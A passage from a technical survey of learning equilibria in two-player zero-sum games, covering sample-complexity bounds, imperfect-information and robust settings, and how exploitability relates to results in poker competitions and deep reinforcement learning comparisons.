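The theorem bounds the duality gap of the penalised game, but the true gap also includes the bias from regularisation. With uniform reference policies, this bias adds at most $\tau H(\ln A + \ln B)$. In the running example with $\tau = 0.1$, this limit is 4.6, and the largest possible gap is 10. If a reference policy never takes some action, the penalty for taking it is infinite and this bound on the bias no longer applies.

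To get a true gap of $\varepsilon$ through this bound, $\tau$ must be proportional to $\varepsilon$. A penalised gap of order $1/(\tau n)$ then reaches $\varepsilon$ only after order $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same as without regularisation, so the faster rate is lost. That rate is useful when staying close to the reference policy is itself part of the goal.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also give a version that replaces the exact solution at each step with $T$ rounds of self-play. Its last iterate has the same $1/n$ rate, plus an optimisation error of order $1/\sqrt T$.

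### Games with hidden information

Bounds for games with hidden information replace $S$ with the number of information sets, $X$ for the first player and $Y$ for the second. In sampled play, each player sees only their own information sets, actions and payoffs.

A simple game shows why the number of information sets matters. Chance deals the first player one of $X$ equally likely cards, and the player chooses among $A$ actions with unknown average payoffs. Each card is a separate bandit problem that takes order $A/\varepsilon^2$ deals to solve, and each card comes up on average once in $X$ games. The player therefore needs order $XA/\varepsilon^2$ games.

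Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022) matched this in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* with algorithms that need $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ games, ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of $H$. The best earlier bound was $(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$. One of their algorithms is a form of counterfactual regret minimisation.

The improvement comes from balanced exploration. Suppose one action leads to one information set and another leads to 99. A player who explores both actions equally often reaches each of the 99 sets in about one game in 200, even if the opponent's moves and chance events never prevent it. If the player instead chooses the second action 99% of the time, they reach all 100 sets equally often.

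Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting to Game Trees in Zero-Sum Imperfect Information Games*, worked out how the amount of data needed depends on the length of the game, $H$. Let $A_X$ and $B_Y$ be the two players' total numbers of actions, each summed over that player's information sets. They prove a lower bound of order $H(A_X+B_Y)/\varepsilon^2$ and give an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors if the structure of the information sets is known in advance. A second algorithm discovers the structure as it plays and needs more data by a factor of $H$.

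With perfect recall, each player's average policy can be stored as a single table of the reach-weighted probabilities described earlier, rather than as a mixture of policies. But the table is often very large. Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe has 23.3 million information sets with up to nine actions each, so reaching a gap of 0.1 could take about $2 \times 10^{10}$ games, ignoring constants and powers of $H$.

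These bounds are a poor choice when both players see the state. The earlier ten-step Markov game with two states and two actions per player has about a billion information sets in tree form, but the leading term for Nash-VI is only $8{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

### Large state spaces

When there are too many states for a table, the learner can use a general class of functions to predict payoffs. Jin, Liu and Yu (2021) study this for self-play in *The Power of Exploiter*. While the main player learns, a second learner, the exploiter, looks for weaknesses in the main player's current policy. The amount of play needed to find an approximate equilibrium depends not on the number of states but on the multi-agent Bellman–Eluder dimension, which measures how hard the function class is to explore.

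In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) use a fixed dataset to compute upper and lower bounds on the payoffs of whole policies. From these they bound each candidate policy's duality gap, then choose the candidate with the smallest bound. Their theorem covers how much data this takes, but doesn't guarantee that the computation is fast.

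Their coverage condition is never stricter than Cui and Du's and can be much weaker. Suppose the data barely cover one deviation but cover another well, and the first earns at most 0.01 more than the second. The bound can then use the second deviation's coverage, with 0.01 added to the bound. In the worst case, no such substitute exists and the two conditions are the same.

The gap in this theorem covers only deviations within a chosen class of policies, so it can be zero even when the true gap is large, as can exploitability within a pool. Zhang and colleagues relate their result to unrestricted deviations under an extra assumption about how rich the class is.

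### Robust variants

A robust policy has to do well even if the real transition probabilities differ somewhat from those in the training data. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extend Q-FTRL to this setting. With a simulator, their algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate robust equilibrium from

$$\frac{H^3S(A+B)\min\{H,\,1/R\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

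samples, up to logarithms, where $R$ is the level of uncertainty. They also prove a matching lower bound. The guarantee is the robust counterpart of the one-player-at-a-time definition, since it limits what either player could gain by switching.

More uncertainty can reduce the number of samples needed for learning. In the running example, $R = 0.5$ reduces it from $2 \times 10^7$ to $4 \times 10^6$. Chen, Chi and colleagues explain a similar effect in one-player problems where total variation distance measures the uncertainty. Robust values differ less from state to state, so estimating them takes fewer samples. With chi-squared divergence, however, a large uncertainty raises the number of samples needed.

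Regret bounds for robust games don't always limit the duality gap. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, bound the difference between the robust value of the game and the payoff of the policy pair in each episode. They note that this bound does not certify an approximate equilibrium, because it leaves out what each player could gain by deviating.

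## Exploitability compared with results in actual matches

The guarantees so far limit how much a policy can lose to a best response. People who enter programs in competitions want to beat particular opponents, and low exploitability does not reliably predict whether a program will do so.

One inequality links the two. Let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the exploitabilities of agents A and B, averaged over seats. If they play equally often in each seat, neither can win more from the other than a best response would. A's average winnings per game, $w$, therefore satisfy

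$$-\varepsilon_A \;\le\; w \;\le\; \varepsilon_B.$$

When both agents are exploitable for hundreds of mbb/g, the inequality leaves the result almost completely open.

### The poker competitions of 2010 and 2012

Johanson and colleagues computed the exact exploitability of seven programs from the limit hold'em events of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) later added more match results. All figures are in mbb/g, and the match results include 95% margins.

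| Program | Exploitability | Winnings against Rockhopper | Winnings against PULPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 | 2 ± 4 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 | 9 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 | 1 ± 5 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | | 7 ± 5 |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 | −32 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 | |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 | −125 ± 5 |

Five of these programs (the two Hyperboreans, GGValuta, Rockhopper and PULPO) have match results within 10 mbb/g of each other, if Rockhopper counts as breaking even against itself. Their exploitabilities range from 135 to 399 mbb/g, a spread that the match results don't predict.

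The competition ranked programs in two ways. In the instant runoff, the organisers repeatedly removed the program with the worst results until one was left. Rockhopper won, although three of the programs it beat were less exploitable. The total bankroll event ranked programs by their winnings against all the entrants, and PULPO, the most exploitable of the five, won.

PULPO always takes the same action in the same situation, which makes it easier to exploit but helps it against weak opponents. Its designers weren't trying to approximate an equilibrium. PULPO won 125 mbb/g from Littlerock, while Rockhopper won 77 and Hyperborean.IRO won 70. In an event that adds up winnings, a large profit from one weak entrant can outweigh several small losses to strong ones.

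Exploitability predicted match results better in 2012. Johanson measured four programs that year, and the least exploitable, Slumbot at 91 mbb/g, won both events. Hyperborean.IRO, at 106, lost only 4 to Slumbot. The other two, at 249 and 324, lost 21 and 18 to it, respectively.

Seven programs in one year and four in another are too few to establish how well exploitability predicts match results. *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) cites a broader test in which Kevin Waugh played a pool of Leduc poker policies against each other. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 when policies were ranked by total bankroll and 0.30 when they were ranked by instant runoff.

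### Overfitting to a simplified game

The 2010 programs were so exploitable partly because their designers had solved simplified versions of hold'em that group similar hands. Johanson and colleagues found that during training, exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose, while exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. They call this a form of overfitting. Designers had expected more accurate solutions of the simplified game to be harder to exploit in the real one.

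Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, report results for two simplified games with about 57 million information sets each. In the second game, players forget which groups their hands belonged to earlier, so a game of about the same size can use much finer groups. The table shows exploitability in real hold'em, measured in mbb/g.

| Card groups per betting round | Lowest value during CFR training | After further CFR training | With CFR-BR |
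|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 277 | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000, with forgetting | 241 | 289 | 61 |

The last column comes from CFR-BR, a method designed to avoid the problem. One player learns by counterfactual regret minimisation in the simplified game, while the opponent plays best responses in the real game. Computing a full best response on every iteration would take far too long, so the program samples some of the shared cards, computes best responses only for the rest of the hand, and trains the opponent's earlier decisions by regret minimisation. The learner's average policy approaches the least exploitable one that the simplified game can represent.

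A simplified game can therefore contain policies that are much less exploitable than its own equilibrium. Even in a game with two card groups per round, CFR-BR produced a policy with an exploitability of 218 that fits on a floppy disk. Five of the seven programs from 2010 were more exploitable.

The CFR-BR policies were less than a third as exploitable as the ordinary CFR policies from the same simplified games, yet they lost to them by between 17 and 26 mbb/g. With ten groups, theory predicts this result, because the CFR policy is close to an equilibrium of the simplified game and no policy in that game, including the CFR-BR policy, can beat it by more than a small amount. CFR-BR gives up some payoff against opponents limited to the same simplified game in order to defend against opponents who can play the full game.

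The CFR policies also did better against a third program, which used a simplified game a hundred times larger. A designer choosing between the two methods by match results against other programs of the time would have picked the more exploitable policy.

For each grouping method that Johanson and colleagues tested in hold'em, using more groups, and so a larger simplified game, lowered exploitability, although earlier work on toy poker had found cases where finer groups made a policy much worse. Johanson and colleagues also trained a policy as if winners received 7% extra. Its exploitability in the real game was 227 mbb/g, compared with 235 for the policy trained on the true payoffs. They suggest that the bonus may mask some of the errors that grouping causes.

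### Cepheus and a lifetime of play

In 2012, the Alberta group ran CFR-BR on a still larger simplified game, using about two terabytes of memory. Exploitability reached 26.6 mbb/g and was barely falling. Johanson writes that this convinced the group that grouping cards would not get them to their target of 1 mbb/g.

They reached it by solving the full game. Their program Cepheus used CFR+, a faster version of counterfactual regret minimisation, and compressed its data to fit the available memory and disk space. The computation took three months. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), reprinted in Johanson's thesis, reports an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g and calls the game "essentially" solved.

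The word "essentially" has a statistical meaning here. Imagine someone who knows a perfect counter-strategy to Cepheus and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 thousandths, so the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{5{,}000}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.64 \text{ mbb/g}.$$

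To be 95% confident of a real advantage, the player's average would have to exceed 1.64 standard errors, or about 1.05 mbb/g. The true advantage is 0.986 mbb/g, so even after a lifetime of perfect play, the average would fall below that threshold slightly more than half the time.

By the same calculation, a perfect opponent who wins 135 mbb/g against the least exploitable program of 2010 needs only about 3,700 hands, or 19 hours at the same pace, to confirm that the counter-strategy works. Finding that counter-strategy would be much harder.

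### Seven learning algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind for deep reinforcement learning. Researchers had long believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make a network more likely to choose actions that brought higher rewards, fail in games with hidden information because self-play cycles through strategies without converging. They therefore built specialised methods based on game theory. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the ordinary methods had merely been badly tuned, because their updates closely resemble those of magnetic mirror descent, which had done well in small games.

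They tested seven algorithms:

- Three general policy-gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent (MMD), PPO and phasic policy gradient (PPG).
- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which repeatedly learns best responses to the average of its past policies.
- Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a pool of policies and learns best responses to an equilibrium within the pool.
- ESCHER, a deep-learning version of counterfactual regret minimisation.
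- R-NaD, a regularised policy-gradient method that DeepMind developed for the board game Stratego.

The games were liar's dice and the four hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex described earlier.

In the first stage, the team trained each algorithm on each game with 50 combinations of settings and three random seeds per combination, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then retrained the five best combinations for each algorithm and game in another 1,750 runs, using ten new seeds to keep lucky first-stage results out of the final comparison. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps.

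None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general ones on exploitability. The general methods, MMD, PPO and PPG, performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in some games but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO did well only in 3×3 Dark Hex, where some of its runs found an equilibrium and others with the same settings didn't.

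The methods ranked similarly in the matches. The table shows how much MMD won per game against three of the specialised methods when they alternated seats, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt 3×3 Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
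| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

PPO and PPG were within 0.03 of MMD in every game, and R-NaD either came close to all three or lost to them. But how much a program loses to a common opponent poorly predicts how it does against others. In Dark Hex, MMD beat ESCHER by far more than it beat PSRO, yet PSRO beat ESCHER by only 0.03.

Exploitability and match results probably agreed better here than in the 2010 competition because the differences between methods were large and nobody had designed these agents to profit from weak entrants. The team also used exploitability to choose which policies would play the matches, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

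Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games they used are similar. They tested only the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and a wider search might find better settings for the specialised methods. Preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability would keep falling after 10 million steps for every algorithm, so longer training could change the ranking. The general methods may also have had an advantage, because their default level of randomness came from earlier work by Sokota and colleagues on the same kind of game.

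### Does the worst case matter?

A best response requires complete knowledge of the policy, which real opponents rarely have. Johanson and colleagues found that the best program of 2010 lost 135 mbb/g to a best response, while a strong professional aims to win about 50. They thought it unlikely that anyone could win 135 without already knowing the whole policy. Davis and colleagues add that an opponent who has to learn the policy during play is even worse off than one who has the policy but too little computing power.

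This objection is strongest for a private program that plays short matches, and much weaker for one that anybody can download and study. The attackers who beat KataGo needed only a frozen copy to practise against, and a human expert then won with the same strategy. A designer who doesn't know how long a policy will be used, or who will study it, has good reason to care about the worst case.

Davis and colleagues also argue that exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Suppose two policies each break even except for one flaw. Policy A loses 1 whenever the opponent opens with left. Policy B loses 1 only if the opponent enters one particular sequence of ten left-or-right moves. Both have an exploitability of 1. An opponent who tries 100 random games and then repeats whatever worked will almost certainly find A's flaw, but has only a 9% chance of finding B's.

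Policies with equal exploitability can also win very different amounts from the same weak player. Kuhn poker has a whole family of equilibria. In the first seat, the player bets with the jack, the lowest card, with probability $\alpha$, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3, and adjusts the other probabilities to match. Against an opponent who never bets or calls, the jack wins 1 when the player bets and loses 1 otherwise, so it earns $2\alpha - 1$ on average. The queen breaks even and the king earns 1. The average over the three cards is

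$$\frac{(2\alpha - 1) + 0 + 1}{3} = \frac{2\alpha}{3}.$$

This is 0 for one equilibrium and 2/9 for another, although the exploitability of both is zero.

### Why match results need a fixed set of opponents

Match results can be intransitive, meaning that policy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. Rudolph and colleagues give this as a reason for measuring exploitability, along with research groups' use of different opponents.

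Intransitivity makes a ranking depend on who enters. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors tournament has three players who always choose rock, one who always chooses paper, one who always chooses scissors and one who mixes uniformly. The paper player beats three opponents and loses to one, and so finishes first. If three more scissors players enter, the paper player has three wins and four losses and finishes behind the uniform player, while the rock players come first, although nobody has changed their policy. In both tournaments, the uniform player has an exploitability of 0 and every other player has an exploitability of 1.

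A match against an equilibrium player doesn't solve this, although researchers often use one as a safety check. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) train a poker agent to exploit weak opponents and show that it nearly breaks even against an equilibrium policy. Always playing rock also breaks even against the equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors. Such a match can reveal some mistakes, but it gives no upper bound on exploitability.

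### Strength against limited opponents

Davis and colleagues propose replacing the single perfect opponent with a range of weaker ones. A response function $f$ takes the first player's policy and returns the policy that the opponent will use against it. The first player's score is then

$$v_f(\pi) = V^{\pi, f(\pi)}.$$

The score equals $V^{\pi,*}$ if $f$ is a best response and is at least $V^{\pi,*}$ for any weaker $f$. One convenient family of response functions uses Monte Carlo tree search with different numbers of practice games against the policy. In the example with the ten-move sequence, 100 random practice games distinguish A from B, but with 5,000 the opponent would find B's flaw 99% of the time, so both policies again look equally weak. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend using several response functions of different strengths.

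They single out functions that they call pretty-good responses. With such a function, the opponent never gains by responding to the wrong policy:

$$V^{\pi,f(\pi)} \;\le\; V^{\pi,f(\pi')} \qquad \text{for every } \pi \text{ and } \pi'.$$

The score is then a guarantee against anyone who uses $f$, even someone who has misjudged the policy. A best response within a simplified game has this property.

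It also makes the score possible to optimise. Let a no-regret learner play $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ against an opponent who answers each with $f(\pi_t)$. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average policy and $\varepsilon$ the learner's regret per round. For any rival policy $\pi'$,

$$\begin{aligned}
V^{\pi',f(\pi')} &\le \frac1T\sum_t V^{\pi',f(\pi_t)} && \text{(pretty-good response)}\\
&\le \frac1T\sum_t V^{\pi_t,f(\pi_t)} + \varepsilon && \text{(low regret)}\\
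&\le \frac1T\sum_t V^{\pi_t,f(\bar\pi)} + \varepsilon && \text{(pretty-good response)}\\
&= V^{\bar\pi,f(\bar\pi)} + \varepsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

Therefore, no rival can score more than $\varepsilon$ above the average policy. When $f$ is a best response, this is the basic idea of CFR-BR. Davis and colleagues used this approach to train Leduc poker policies that did better against tree-search opponents than an equilibrium policy did.

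This measure's weakness is that its result depends on the choice of $f$. A policy that scores well against tree search may do badly against an opponent that learns in some other way.

### Share of the available winnings

A policy can also be judged by how much of the available profit it wins from a weak opponent. Murgoci and colleagues measure this by dividing a player's winnings by those of a best response to the same opponent. The table gives this ratio for an equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker, calculated from their figures for winnings in chips per hand, averaged over both seats.

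| Opponent | Equilibrium policy wins | Best response wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 | 14% |
| Calls too often | 0.096 | 0.375 | 26% |
| Bets at almost every opportunity | 0.111 | 0.333 | 33% |
| Bets and calls only with the king | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0% |
| Always bets and calls with the queen | 0.166 | 0.217 | 76% |

The equilibrium policy wins nothing from the player who acts only with a king, because that player's mistakes lose no chips against it. Against seven weak opponents, including these five, the equilibrium policy wins an average of 0.08 chips per hand and a best response wins 0.41. AlphaExploitem, which uses the record of earlier hands, won about 0.38 against the same opponents after training against them. Against seven opponents it had not trained against, it won about 0.10 of a possible 0.20.

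The ratio becomes unstable when a best response can win little from the opponent. Murgoci and colleagues leave out one opponent that plays almost perfectly, because a best response wins only 0.001 from it and noise would dominate the result.

Averages over opponents can also mislead. Caen and colleagues report that StratFormer, their adaptive agent for Leduc poker, won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium policy across 12 opponents. Its gain against the wildest bettor was 0.821, and without that opponent the average falls to about 0.04. Against a player who called slightly too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium policy.

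### Safe exploitation

An agent can exploit weak opponents and still limit its risk by playing only policies whose exploitability is at most a chosen bound $B$. By definition, its expected payoff is then at least $V^* - B$ per game against any opponent, including one who pretends to be weak and then switches strategy.

The restricted Nash response is an established way to find such policies. The designer solves an altered game in which the opponent must follow a model of their observed play with probability $p$ and may do anything the rest of the time. With $p = 0$ the solution is an equilibrium policy, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. Compared with the best response, intermediate values can reduce exploitability by a larger proportion than they reduce the gain. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) report that against one Leduc player who called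 far too often, $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

Their own agent adjusts $p$ during play. It starts from an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 types of situation. It models a deviation from equilibrium only when the confidence interval for an action's frequency lies clearly outside the equilibrium range, and then uses the smallest deviation that fits the interval. From this cautious model it computes a candidate policy, measures the candidate's exploitability exactly, and plays it only if the exploitability is within the allowed limit.

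Li and Huang tested this over 800 hands against each of 24 opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. They measured gains relative to the equilibrium policy over the final fifth of the hands.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Equilibrium play until test bets prove profitable | 0.034 | not computed |
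| Best response to the model in half the hands, chosen at random | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The third method gains slightly more than the budgeted one but is almost 14 times as exploitable. Its best response to the model is an extreme policy, and using it only half the time roughly halves the damage. The fixed $p$ of 0.5 stayed within the budget, but that method does not enforce it. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed $p$ of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

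The limit on the agent's loss holds even if the model is wrong. When an opponent computed a new best response every time the agent changed its policy, the agent's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063 chips. The same agent without a budget lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand. Across three small games and 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents, the loss never exceeded the computed limit, apart from rounding in the solver.

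The drawback is that the agent gains little over short matches. It won about 18% of what a best response would have won. Small errors spread over many decisions take on the order of a thousand observations to confirm, so after 800 hands the agent had deviated from equilibrium play against only one of the 12 opponents who made such errors. After 5,000 hands, it had deviated against seven.

The method also requires computing an exact best response to every candidate policy. That takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc poker but is impractical during play in a game as large as limit hold'em. A trained attacker couldn't replace the calculation, because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability and the budget requires an upper bound.

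### What an evaluation should report

These measures answer different questions, so the right choice depends on how someone will use the policy.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How much could an opponent who knows the policy win? | Exploitability, or bounds on it |
| How hard is it to find a weakness? | Losses to limited opponents with increasing budgets |
| Which of these entrants will win this event? | Matches between all of them |
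| How much profit does the policy leave behind? | Share of best-response winnings, for each opponent |
| How much does an adaptive agent risk? | Highest exploitability of any policy it plays |

An evaluation of a fixed policy should report its exploitability in the full game, state the convention and unit, and say whether the figure is exact or a lower bound from an attack. It should also include a complete table of match results with margins of error, because a single average doesn't show whether the results are intransitive or how much of a policy's winnings came from one weak entrant. If the policy is meant to beat ordinary players, the report should also list its winnings against each kind of weak opponent, alongside the winnings of an equilibrium policy and a best response against the same opponents.

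Researchers should run the same tests on an adaptive agent and record the policies it plays. They should include opponents who change their behaviour once the agent has adapted, and use matches long enough for the agent to learn.
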